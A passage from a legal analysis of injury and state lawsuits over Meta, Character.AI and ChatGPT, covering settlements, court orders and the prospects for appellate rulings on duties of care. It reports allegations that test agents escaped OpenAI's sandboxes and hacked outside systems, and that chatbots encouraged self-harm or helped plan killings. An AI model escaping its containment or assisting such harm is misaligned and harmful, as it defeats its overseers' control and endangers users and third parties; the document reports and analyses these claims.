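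The same day, the digital rights group EFF (2026) published objections that no party to the case had a reason to raise. It argued that young people would lose some of their ability to speak, find information and form communities. It also said that age checks would force users of all ages to hand over more personal information, reducing their anonymity and exposing their data to breaches and government requests.

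A court might not have been able to impose some of these terms after a trial. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred the injured users' product claims over missing time limits and overnight blocks, but the settlement requires both. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of a California law that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Meta agreed to hide them, so no court had to decide whether the states could have forced it to. If a legislature copies the terms to bind TikTok and YouTube, those companies can raise the same objections in court.

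### What supporters and critics made of the design rules

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, emphasized that the changes take effect within months. An appeal after a verdict could have taken years, and Meta might have won. The Wisconsin Department of Justice called the deal a "down payment" on a safer industry. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said young people had for years wanted protections such as hidden like counts and quieter notifications.

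Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reminds critics that a settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. That is a fair reply to complaints that the deal did not include everything, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the deal left unchanged the feature most responsible for the harm. Cooper argued that the recommendation algorithm drives compulsive use, and the settlement only requires Meta to remind teenagers every 90 days that they can switch to a chronological feed. Evidence from the litigation indicates that very few people change such settings. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that the settlement also left endless scrolling in place.

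Some people who otherwise welcomed the audit criticized it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, objected that parents will not see the data. Lawrence read the terms to mean that the auditor will check whether Meta has installed the promised tools, not whether fewer children are using the apps compulsively. Cooper thought the committee could still tell the auditor to measure harm when it draws up a work plan, because nothing in the agreement forbids that.

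Confidential reports would also limit what other companies can learn. Suppose the auditor finds that a two-hour limit barely changes how well teenagers sleep but an overnight block helps a great deal. The attorneys general would know this but might be unable to disclose it. The finding would be useful to an AI developer deciding how to protect young chatbot users, and to a court comparing the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

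Platformer objected that rules about teenagers' notifications should come from Congress, not from a bargain among companies. Soon after the settlement, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that the new laws bar social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, and require AI companies to have guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm. The statute appears to go further than the settlement on feeds, and it binds all covered companies, whether or not they settled.

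The settlement also did not end the private suits. Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expected that Meta might succeed in moving the industry towards strict age checks but would not stop the injury suits.

### The school districts that lost and appealed

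In November 2026 a California appeals court did rule on the duties of social media companies. It upheld Kuhl's decision that four school districts could not sue Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok for negligence or nuisance over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts were from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island.

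The districts could get this ruling because they had lost early on a question of law. The Breathitt County district made similar claims in federal court, and Gonzalez Rogers let its case go forward. All four companies paid to settle shortly before a trial on what they had done. So only the claims that failed reached an appeals court, a pattern similar to the one Albiston found in family-leave cases.

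A company could cite the California ruling if a school district sued it over the cost of dealing with students' use of chatbots. The ruling would be persuasive authority elsewhere and, if published, would bind California's trial courts. It does not determine what a company owes to the children who use its product, because a court can find a duty to an injured user but not to an institution that bears the cost of the injury. The duty to users is directly at issue in *K.G.M.*, where Meta's appeal is pending.

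## Character.AI: one pretrial order, then settlement

Ten months before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot company owes a duty of care to a teenager who uses its app. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before an appeals court could review her ruling.

### The suit over Sewell Setzer's death

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with AI characters, and he grew attached to some based on *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed him spending more time alone and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and suspected social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024.

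His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the case for her, according to Tech Policy Press's *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The defendants were the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet, which Garcia later dropped from the case.

Her main claims were product liability and negligence, for designing a dangerous app and failing to warn about it. She also accused the company of deceiving users with characters that insisted they were real people, profiting unfairly from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and intentionally causing her emotional distress.

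Google was a defendant because of its history with Character.AI's founders. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, which Google refused to release to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They then left to start Character.AI. In August 2024, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

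### What Judge Conway decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Her *Order* (2025) therefore makes no findings about what happened.

Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida's supreme court follows a model rule that does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car and a chair. Conway let the product claims about the app's design proceed. Her examples of design choices were the lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. A character displays those mannerisms through its words, which shows why Goldman called Conway's line between design and ideas illusory.

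Conway had little Florida law to work with. In what became the best-known order on chatbots, she relied partly on a state trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product, and partly on a recommendation in a suit against the dating app Grindr. Grindr had objected to that recommendation, and the parties ended the case before the trial judge decided whether to adopt it.

On negligence, Garcia first argued that the company had a special relationship with Sewell, like a hospital's with a patient in its custody. Conway found no authority for extending this kind of relationship to a company that controls an app. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it has a duty to take precautions. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway was enough. The same reasoning could cover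 almost any chatbot whose developer knew it might harm users.

Google stayed in the case on two theories. Under one, a company that supplies a component can be liable for the finished product if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing and chips.

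The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models could support an inference that Google knew of the wrongdoing. On substantial help, she distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. Cloud companies often do this for AI developers, so other judges could apply her reasoning to many of them.

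The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway denied their motions but let them try again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on that issue. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits Conway with piercing the corporate veil, which means holding owners responsible for their company's acts, but she had only postponed that question.

She rejected only the emotional distress claim. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

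### The speech question

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech.

Character.AI compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that the company had to explain how a chatbot resembles them and had not. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar "at this stage of the litigation," so she was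 not prepared to call it speech.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that putting words together to convey intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology does it. The dispute is whether speech needs a speaker who means something by it. FIRE's position has some force because Conway had already accepted that the case involved the users' right to receive the output, and a reader can get ideas from a text that no person wrote. But even if a court agreed with FIRE, some claims might survive, since the First Amendment allows liability for some speech, such as defamation.

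Measured against the five questions that courts have yet to settle, the order gives two provisional answers:

| Question | After the order |
|---|---|
| Is the AI system a product? | Yes, for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed |
| Does the First Amendment or Section 230 protect the output? | First Amendment left open; the company did not raise Section 230 |
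| How far does the developer's duty extend? | To a user, on the facts alleged; bystanders were not at issue |
| Which precautions are reasonable? | Not decided |
| What if a person's own act comes between the output and the injury? | Not decided; Conway considered suicide only in deciding whether a duty existed |

Both answers are also only one trial judge's reading of Florida law.

### The companies asked for an appeal

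A federal trial judge can approve an order for immediate appeal if it involves a controlling question of law, there is real room for disagreement about the answer, and an early answer could shorten the case. The appeals court must also agree to hear the appeal. Wyndham got its ruling on the FTC's powers this way, and Google and Character.AI also sought an immediate appeal.

Several outside groups supported them. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, filed a proposed brief, as did FIRE. On its website, NetChoice called prompt guidance from the Eleventh Circuit "crucial" because no national precedent existed. CDT and EFF, which are digital rights groups rather than industry groups, took the same side on the appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway declined to consider four such briefs, calling them unhelpful on whether to allow an appeal, according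 to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

Garcia's lawyers opposed the appeal. They conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts," but argued that answering them would do little to move her case forward (Mealey's *Family* (2025)).

Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two of her reasons: the case would continue even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her, and the appeals judges would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, not just a point of law. The defendants had reason to dispute the first, since they had argued that the First Amendment barred every claim.

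The two sides behaved much as Galanter would have predicted. Google has its own chatbot, Gemini, and could use a favorable ruling for years. Garcia had one case, and a ruling on AI speech in general could only delay or end it. The companies wanted an appellate ruling while the only question was legal and before a jury had heard any evidence. They settled six months after Conway refused to allow that appeal.

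### The January 2026 settlements

A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The Florida filing, as quoted by Dawn, describes "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them."

The parties asked the judges to pause the cases while they completed the agreements (MLex, *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the settlements and that the filings did not disclose the terms. None of the five cases led to a trial or an admission of liability. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young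 people's safety.

The five cases were in federal courts in four states, each in a different appellate circuit. If the families had litigated separately, four appeals courts might eventually have considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, and a disagreement among them could have brought the question to the Supreme Court. Instead, the defendants settled all five cases at once, as Equifax had done with most of the claims over its data breach.

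### How others have used the order

In the Tesla case *Benavides*, Judge Bloom cited Conway's order when discussing obvious dangers. The citation therefore did not strengthen Conway's rulings on products or speech, the parts of the order that matter most to AI developers.

Goldman predicted that the order would lead more lawyers to bring more cases, and more families did sue Character.AI that September. Suits against OpenAI followed. But lawyers had already filed a second suit against Character.AI in December 2024, five months before the order, so Garcia's complaint and the publicity around it may have mattered as much as the order.

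The complaint also prompted government action before any judge had ruled on it. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Center for Humane Technology counts seven states that introduced chatbot bills in the 2025 legislative session and credits high-profile cases like this one. Many state legislatures finish most of their work by early summer, so the order, issued in late May, can have prompted few of those bills. Garcia (2025) later cited the order in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

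People on both sides have described the order as more decisive than it was. The Center for Humane Technology overstated the ruling on the founders. NetChoice said the order held that the First Amendment does not protect generative AI output, although Conway had left that question open. An appellate opinion would have given both sides a more authoritative text to argue about.

### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

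Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders in state court in a complaint dated January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filing in Florida. He alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state makes five claims and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation. In October it filed further allegations that the chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026).

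Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), published on December 7, reports no ruling on these allegations. A decision would probably concern deceptive marketing and children's privacy, and might provide little guidance on how a careful company designs a chatbot.

A contested ruling has also become less likely because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it unable to support the business (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company. A state can usually continue an enforcement case but cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

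Character.AI plans to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform in a December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. If the bankruptcy court approves the sale on those terms, Kentucky could win its case against a company that no longer runs the app.

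Other states have therefore turned to the bankruptcy court. In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice there pointing out that Character.AI had restricted minors' use of its chatbots voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse the restrictions. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' chats (TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18 (the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

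The bankruptcy judge can attach conditions to the sale but does not need to decide whether the company was careless. The attorneys general have no enforceable design rules here like Meta's. If the families obtained promises about Character.AI's design, the public does not know what they are or whether they would bind a buyer.

### A lost precedent or a finished job

On one view, the settlement ended the best early chance of an appellate decision on chatbots. Both sides had already argued the speech question in detail, and groups with different interests wanted the Eleventh Circuit to answer it. Its opinion would have bound federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and other courts would have read it closely.

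But that opinion was still a long way off, because an appeal would normally have had to wait for a final judgment. The Eleventh Circuit could then have decided the First Amendment question itself, but on product liability and duty of care it could only have predicted how Florida's supreme court would rule or referred the questions to that court. It might also have avoided the First Amendment question, for example by finding that Garcia had not proved causation.

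On the other view, the order had already shown that a family could get past a motion to dismiss and had given other lawyers a legal theory to use. Menkel-Meadow would argue that the families then had every right to accept an offer. The bankruptcy makes their decision look wiser. When Character.AI filed, nine months after the agreements, it reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million (CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Families who were still suing would have had to compete with its other creditors, although they could have continued to pursue Google.

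This is a good defense of the families, but it overstates what the order achieved. Conway decided that Garcia could try to prove her case, and never saw evidence about age checks or a warning to parents. Another developer can learn from the order that it may have to defend such a suit, but not which precautions would help it win.

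## ChatGPT: coordinated injury suits and state lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more lawsuits than Character.AI did, from a wider range of plaintiffs. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. Since then, other families, people harmed by users and at least eleven states have sued. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reported in late October that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The families' lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco were still pending on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

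### The Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer

The Raines sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers. They allege that the chatbot became Adam's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, directed him to help or flagged his messages for a person to review. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

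That last allegation matters because a plaintiff in a design case often has to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. If OpenAI already had a working cutoff, it would struggle to argue that one was impossible. But a request for song lyrics is probably easier to recognize than a suicidal teenager, and an overly sensitive cutoff could turn away people who need help. A court deciding whether OpenAI should have used one would need evidence of how often it would have worked and how often it would have gone wrong.

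*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had not explained Adam's last hours, when, he said, the chatbot encouraged the boy and offered to draft his suicide note. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot use them to compare the two accounts.

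The misuse defense resembles General Motors' failed argument in *Larsen* that collisions are not an intended use of a car. California also generally requires manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a court could treat a teenager getting around a safeguard as foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier depression instead concerns whether a safer chatbot would have saved him, which a judge can seldom decide without hearing the evidence.

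### One judge for the California cases

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California in November 2025 and asked the courts to combine their cases with the Raines'. Five of the eight suits were over deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically.

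The seven plaintiffs' petition describes design choices common to their cases: ChatGPT stored intimate details about users, imitated human empathy, agreed with them too readily and was available at any hour. Four of the eight cases also relied on negligence per se, under which a plaintiff can use the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on encouraging suicide and involuntary manslaughter. A family that won this way would not need a ruling on which safeguards a careful developer builds, because the criminal law would supply the standard.

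Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the suits on February 3, 2026, and added four newer ones, bringing the total to twelve. The combined case is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which delayed the first possible ruling on a demurrer, a challenge to the legal basis of a complaint.

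The petition argued that assigning the cases to one judge would avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with "a paucity of appellate authority." That saves time and money, but it could also prolong the shortage of appellate rulings. Appeals courts often take up a question because trial judges have disagreed about it, and disagreement would have been more likely if several judges had heard the twelve cases.

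However, Murphy also named one appeals court, California's First Appellate District, to review the coordinated cases. If the trial judge dismisses a family's entire suit, the family can appeal there at once. If he lets the suit continue, OpenAI can ask the appeals court to intervene early, but the court can refuse without giving reasons. The appeal in *K.G.M.*, the social media case, comes from Los Angeles, which is in a different appellate district. A published opinion from that district would bind the San Francisco trial judge, though the First District could later disagree with it.

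The number of cases has grown quickly. There were about two dozen in July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is also a defendant.

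The claims have also become more varied. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)). A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that also sued Character.AI, announced suits for two people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic and for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in Lebanon.

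A ruling on one kind of claim may not resolve another. The suicide cases are about when a chatbot should end a conversation or call for help. The pastor's case is closer to a dispute over bad professional advice, and a judge might compare ChatGPT with a doctor, a medical website or a book.

### The Soelberg killing in two courts

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates sued that December. Adams's estate, through First County Bank, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court in San Francisco. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune (2025)). This suit is now part of the coordinated proceeding, although the bank and the Raines had opposed coordination.

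Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court. The estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT told him he had computer chips in his brain and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state case covered the same events. The Colorado River doctrine lets federal courts do this in limited circumstances when there is a parallel state case.

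Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The model might have encouraged violence towards Adams without encouraging suicide, or the reverse. The duty to warn also depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it might have known about only one of them. He did not decide whether either claim was valid.

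His decision leaves a second way to get a ruling. If OpenAI settled every case in the coordinated proceeding, Seeborg could still rule on much the same product claims. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings on the First Amendment or Section 230 would bind federal trial judges across the western states. California's supreme court would still have final authority on negligence and product liability.

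### When the user hurts someone else

Adams's estate has a harder legal problem than the Raines because Adams was not the user. The law does not usually require anyone to warn of another person's violence or prevent it, unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

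The woman's parents had lost on a demurrer and appealed, so the court could announce the duty without a trial. The case later settled. Not all other states have accepted the duty, and in 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar one on a psychiatrist.

A chatbot company is not a therapist, though some users treat ChatGPT as one. Plaintiffs can avoid the comparison by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger through carelessness in what its product did, a claim that does not require a special relationship. Judge Conway used similar reasoning for a user in the Character.AI case. A court's decision may depend on whether it thinks OpenAI failed to report a threat or ChatGPT made violence more likely.

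In its motion to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, which Law360 reported, OpenAI presents the case as the first kind. If the federal judge in Florida agrees and dismisses the suit, the plaintiff can immediately appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, so an appellate ruling is again more likely if the plaintiff loses.

Another suit concerns what OpenAI knew about a user. In April 2026 a woman sued because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on April 8, the day before she sued, and suspended his account that day. Her lawyer, Edelson, said the company had refused to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order was an emergency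 measure, so it sets no general rule about when a developer has to act on a warning. But a developer is in a weaker position if it has received a specific complaint about a specific user.

The plaintiff in a later suit, over a murder plot in North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The plaintiff might not have to prove that OpenAI knew about this particular user, because the plaintiff could argue that the company should have designed the chatbot to refuse such requests from anyone.

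In a related case, Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan. He alleges that Jonathan killed himself after Google's Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion, and that Gemini had earlier sent him, armed, to a site near Miami's airport, where nobody was hurt. *Gavalas v. Google* could lead to a ruling on chatbot design even if OpenAI settles all of its own cases. But Google has already shown that it will pay to end similar claims by settling the Character.AI suits.

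### What the states accuse OpenAI of

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that the company suppressed internal safety warnings.

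On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI too. Each filed in its own state's courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas also sued that month, under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon sued in November.

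In the eight October 14 suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They point to its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ or 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix compare both accusations to the earlier state suits against Meta.

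A deception claim depends on whether what a company said was true. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous chatbots, and only one advertises its product as safe for teenagers. A court could hold only that developer liable for deception, even though both took the same precautions. That developer could then comply with the ruling by changing its advertising without changing the chatbot.

A trial could still reveal much about OpenAI's precautions. To prove that the company's safety claims were false, a state would have to show what it tested, what it found and what it did about the results. Families could use any of that evidence that became public. If a judge wrote findings on it, other developers would have a description of inadequate testing, even though the legal rule concerned honesty. Many state consumer laws also prohibit unfair practices, and a test for unfairness like the FTC's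 would bring a court much closer to Learned Hand's formula.

### Iowa's count on testing AI agents

Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Of all the claims against OpenAI, this one relates most closely to how developers test whether their most advanced models are dangerous. All eight state suits mention agents that commit computer crimes and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

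On November 12 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. The complaint says OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The groups also allege that agents from several companies tried to enter other systems, including a university library and an Australian government health database.

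Ordinary injury law would be hard to apply to these events. Product liability may not cover a model still in testing, as Ramakrishnan warned, and the owner of a hacked system may have lost only money and time, which negligence law seldom compensates. A state or group seeking a court order does not have to fit the harm into product liability or negligence.

If a court reached the substance of either case, it would have to consider how a careful developer tests an agent that can hack. It might ask whether the test computers should have been connected to the internet, who was watching the agent, and how quickly the company should have noticed an escape. In Hand's terms, the burden of precautions would include slower and less realistic testing, since an agent may behave differently in a sealed environment than in the real world. A very strict rule might also discourage companies from running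 tests that reveal dangers before release.

Either suit could fail before a court considers any of this. If Iowa's count rests on consumer protection law, as most of the state claims do, OpenAI can argue that an internal test does not involve dealing with consumers. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult for the nonprofits. But judges decide unfair competition claims without a jury and normally explain their decisions, so developers could learn more from a judgment for the nonprofits than from a jury verdict like the one in *Bookout*.

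The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the investigation ends like most of the agency's data security cases, it will result in a consent order with published accusations and no ruling.

### Could OpenAI settle everything?

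| Suits | Where | What a ruling could address |
|---|---|---|
| JCCP 5431, including *Raine* and the Adams estate | State court, San Francisco | Product status, duty to users and others, causation, and precautions if a case reaches trial |
| Soelberg's estate | Federal court, San Francisco | Similar questions for a user with delusions |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida | Duty to a user's victims |
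| Eleven states | State courts | Mostly whether claims about safety were deceptive |
| Iowa's separate count | State court, Iowa | Possibly how a developer should test agents |
| Four nonprofits | State court, San Francisco | Whether testing practices were unfair or unlawful |

OpenAI will probably settle most of the injury suits. It is a defendant in all of them, so it can compare the claims and set a price for each type. A few law firms represent many of the plaintiffs. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought seven of the first eight suits, and they also represented families in the Character.AI litigation. Moen found that one of the Character.AI settlements was part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants," so these firms have recently negotiated a deal covering many claims.

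Both sides also face a long and expensive search for evidence. The petition for coordination predicted terabytes of data and testimony from many company employees and experts. If they settled, OpenAI would avoid having its staff questioned about safety testing, and the law firms wouldn't have to fund years of work on cases they might lose.

Many of the early cases also involve the same model, GPT-4o. Once people stop using it, the number of possible victims stops growing, and OpenAI can estimate what it would cost to pay them all. Toyota was in a similar position when it settled claims over unintended acceleration. But new models may cause new injuries, and settlements with the current plaintiffs would not prevent the people injured later from suing.

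Having cases in so many courts makes it harder to settle them all. Federal suits in different districts can go before one judge for pretrial work, and California can combine cases from its own counties, but no procedure combines cases from the courts of different states. Suppose OpenAI's cases offer fourteen routes to an appellate opinion, one for each of the eleven states plus the coordinated proceeding, Soelberg's estate and the Florida shooting. If each route independently had a 90 percent chance of ending without an opinion, the chance that all fourteen would do so would be about 23 percent.

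The routes are not really independent, however. If the eight states that share lawyers settled together, there would be seven routes, and the chance of no opinion would rise to 48 percent. If all eleven states settled together, it would be 66 percent. Only the three routes that involve injured people are likely to produce an opinion on negligence or product liability, and on the same assumption, the chance that none of them does is 73 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why eleven state lawsuits improve the prospects for a rule of care less than one might expect from their number.

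The states can hold out longer than a grieving family, but they settled with Meta soon after a trial began. Public plaintiffs may therefore be more likely to keep a settlement from being secret than to prevent one. A consent judgment with Iowa could still set out detailed rules for testing agents, which other developers could copy.

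## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and proposals for more rulings

A consent judgment with Iowa would bind OpenAI, but no court would have decided whether other developers must test their agents the same way. Appellate courts have decided such questions in some fields but not others. The table compares six fields, counting the suits over Character.AI and ChatGPT as one field.

| Field | Known claims | Who sued | How the leading cases ended | Highest court to rule | Which of the five questions it answered |
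|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash design | Unknown, but 1.8 million disabling road injuries in 1965 alone | Occupants and families | General Motors won *Evans* and lost *Larsen*, both on appeal | State supreme courts, following federal appeals courts | How far the duty extends |
| Software in machines | 6 Therac-25 overdoses; about 500 Toyota claims | Patients, drivers, families | Settled, in *Bookout*, after a verdict | Trial courts | None |
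| Data breaches | More than 50 FTC cases by 2015; over 230 federal suits in 2000–2010 | FTC, states, customers, employees | Wyndham and UPMC settled after losing appeals; LabMD won its appeal | Supreme courts of Pennsylvania and Georgia | Duty: yes in Pennsylvania, no in Georgia |
| Automated driving | At least 13 | Drivers, passengers, bystanders | Mostly settled; Tesla won two trials and lost *Benavides* | Appeals courts, on punitive damages and class actions | None |
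| Social media | More than 6,000 | Young users, families, schools, states | Mostly settled; *K.G.M.* verdict on appeal | Ninth Circuit; a California appeals court | Section 230, for some design claims; no negligence claim for school districts |
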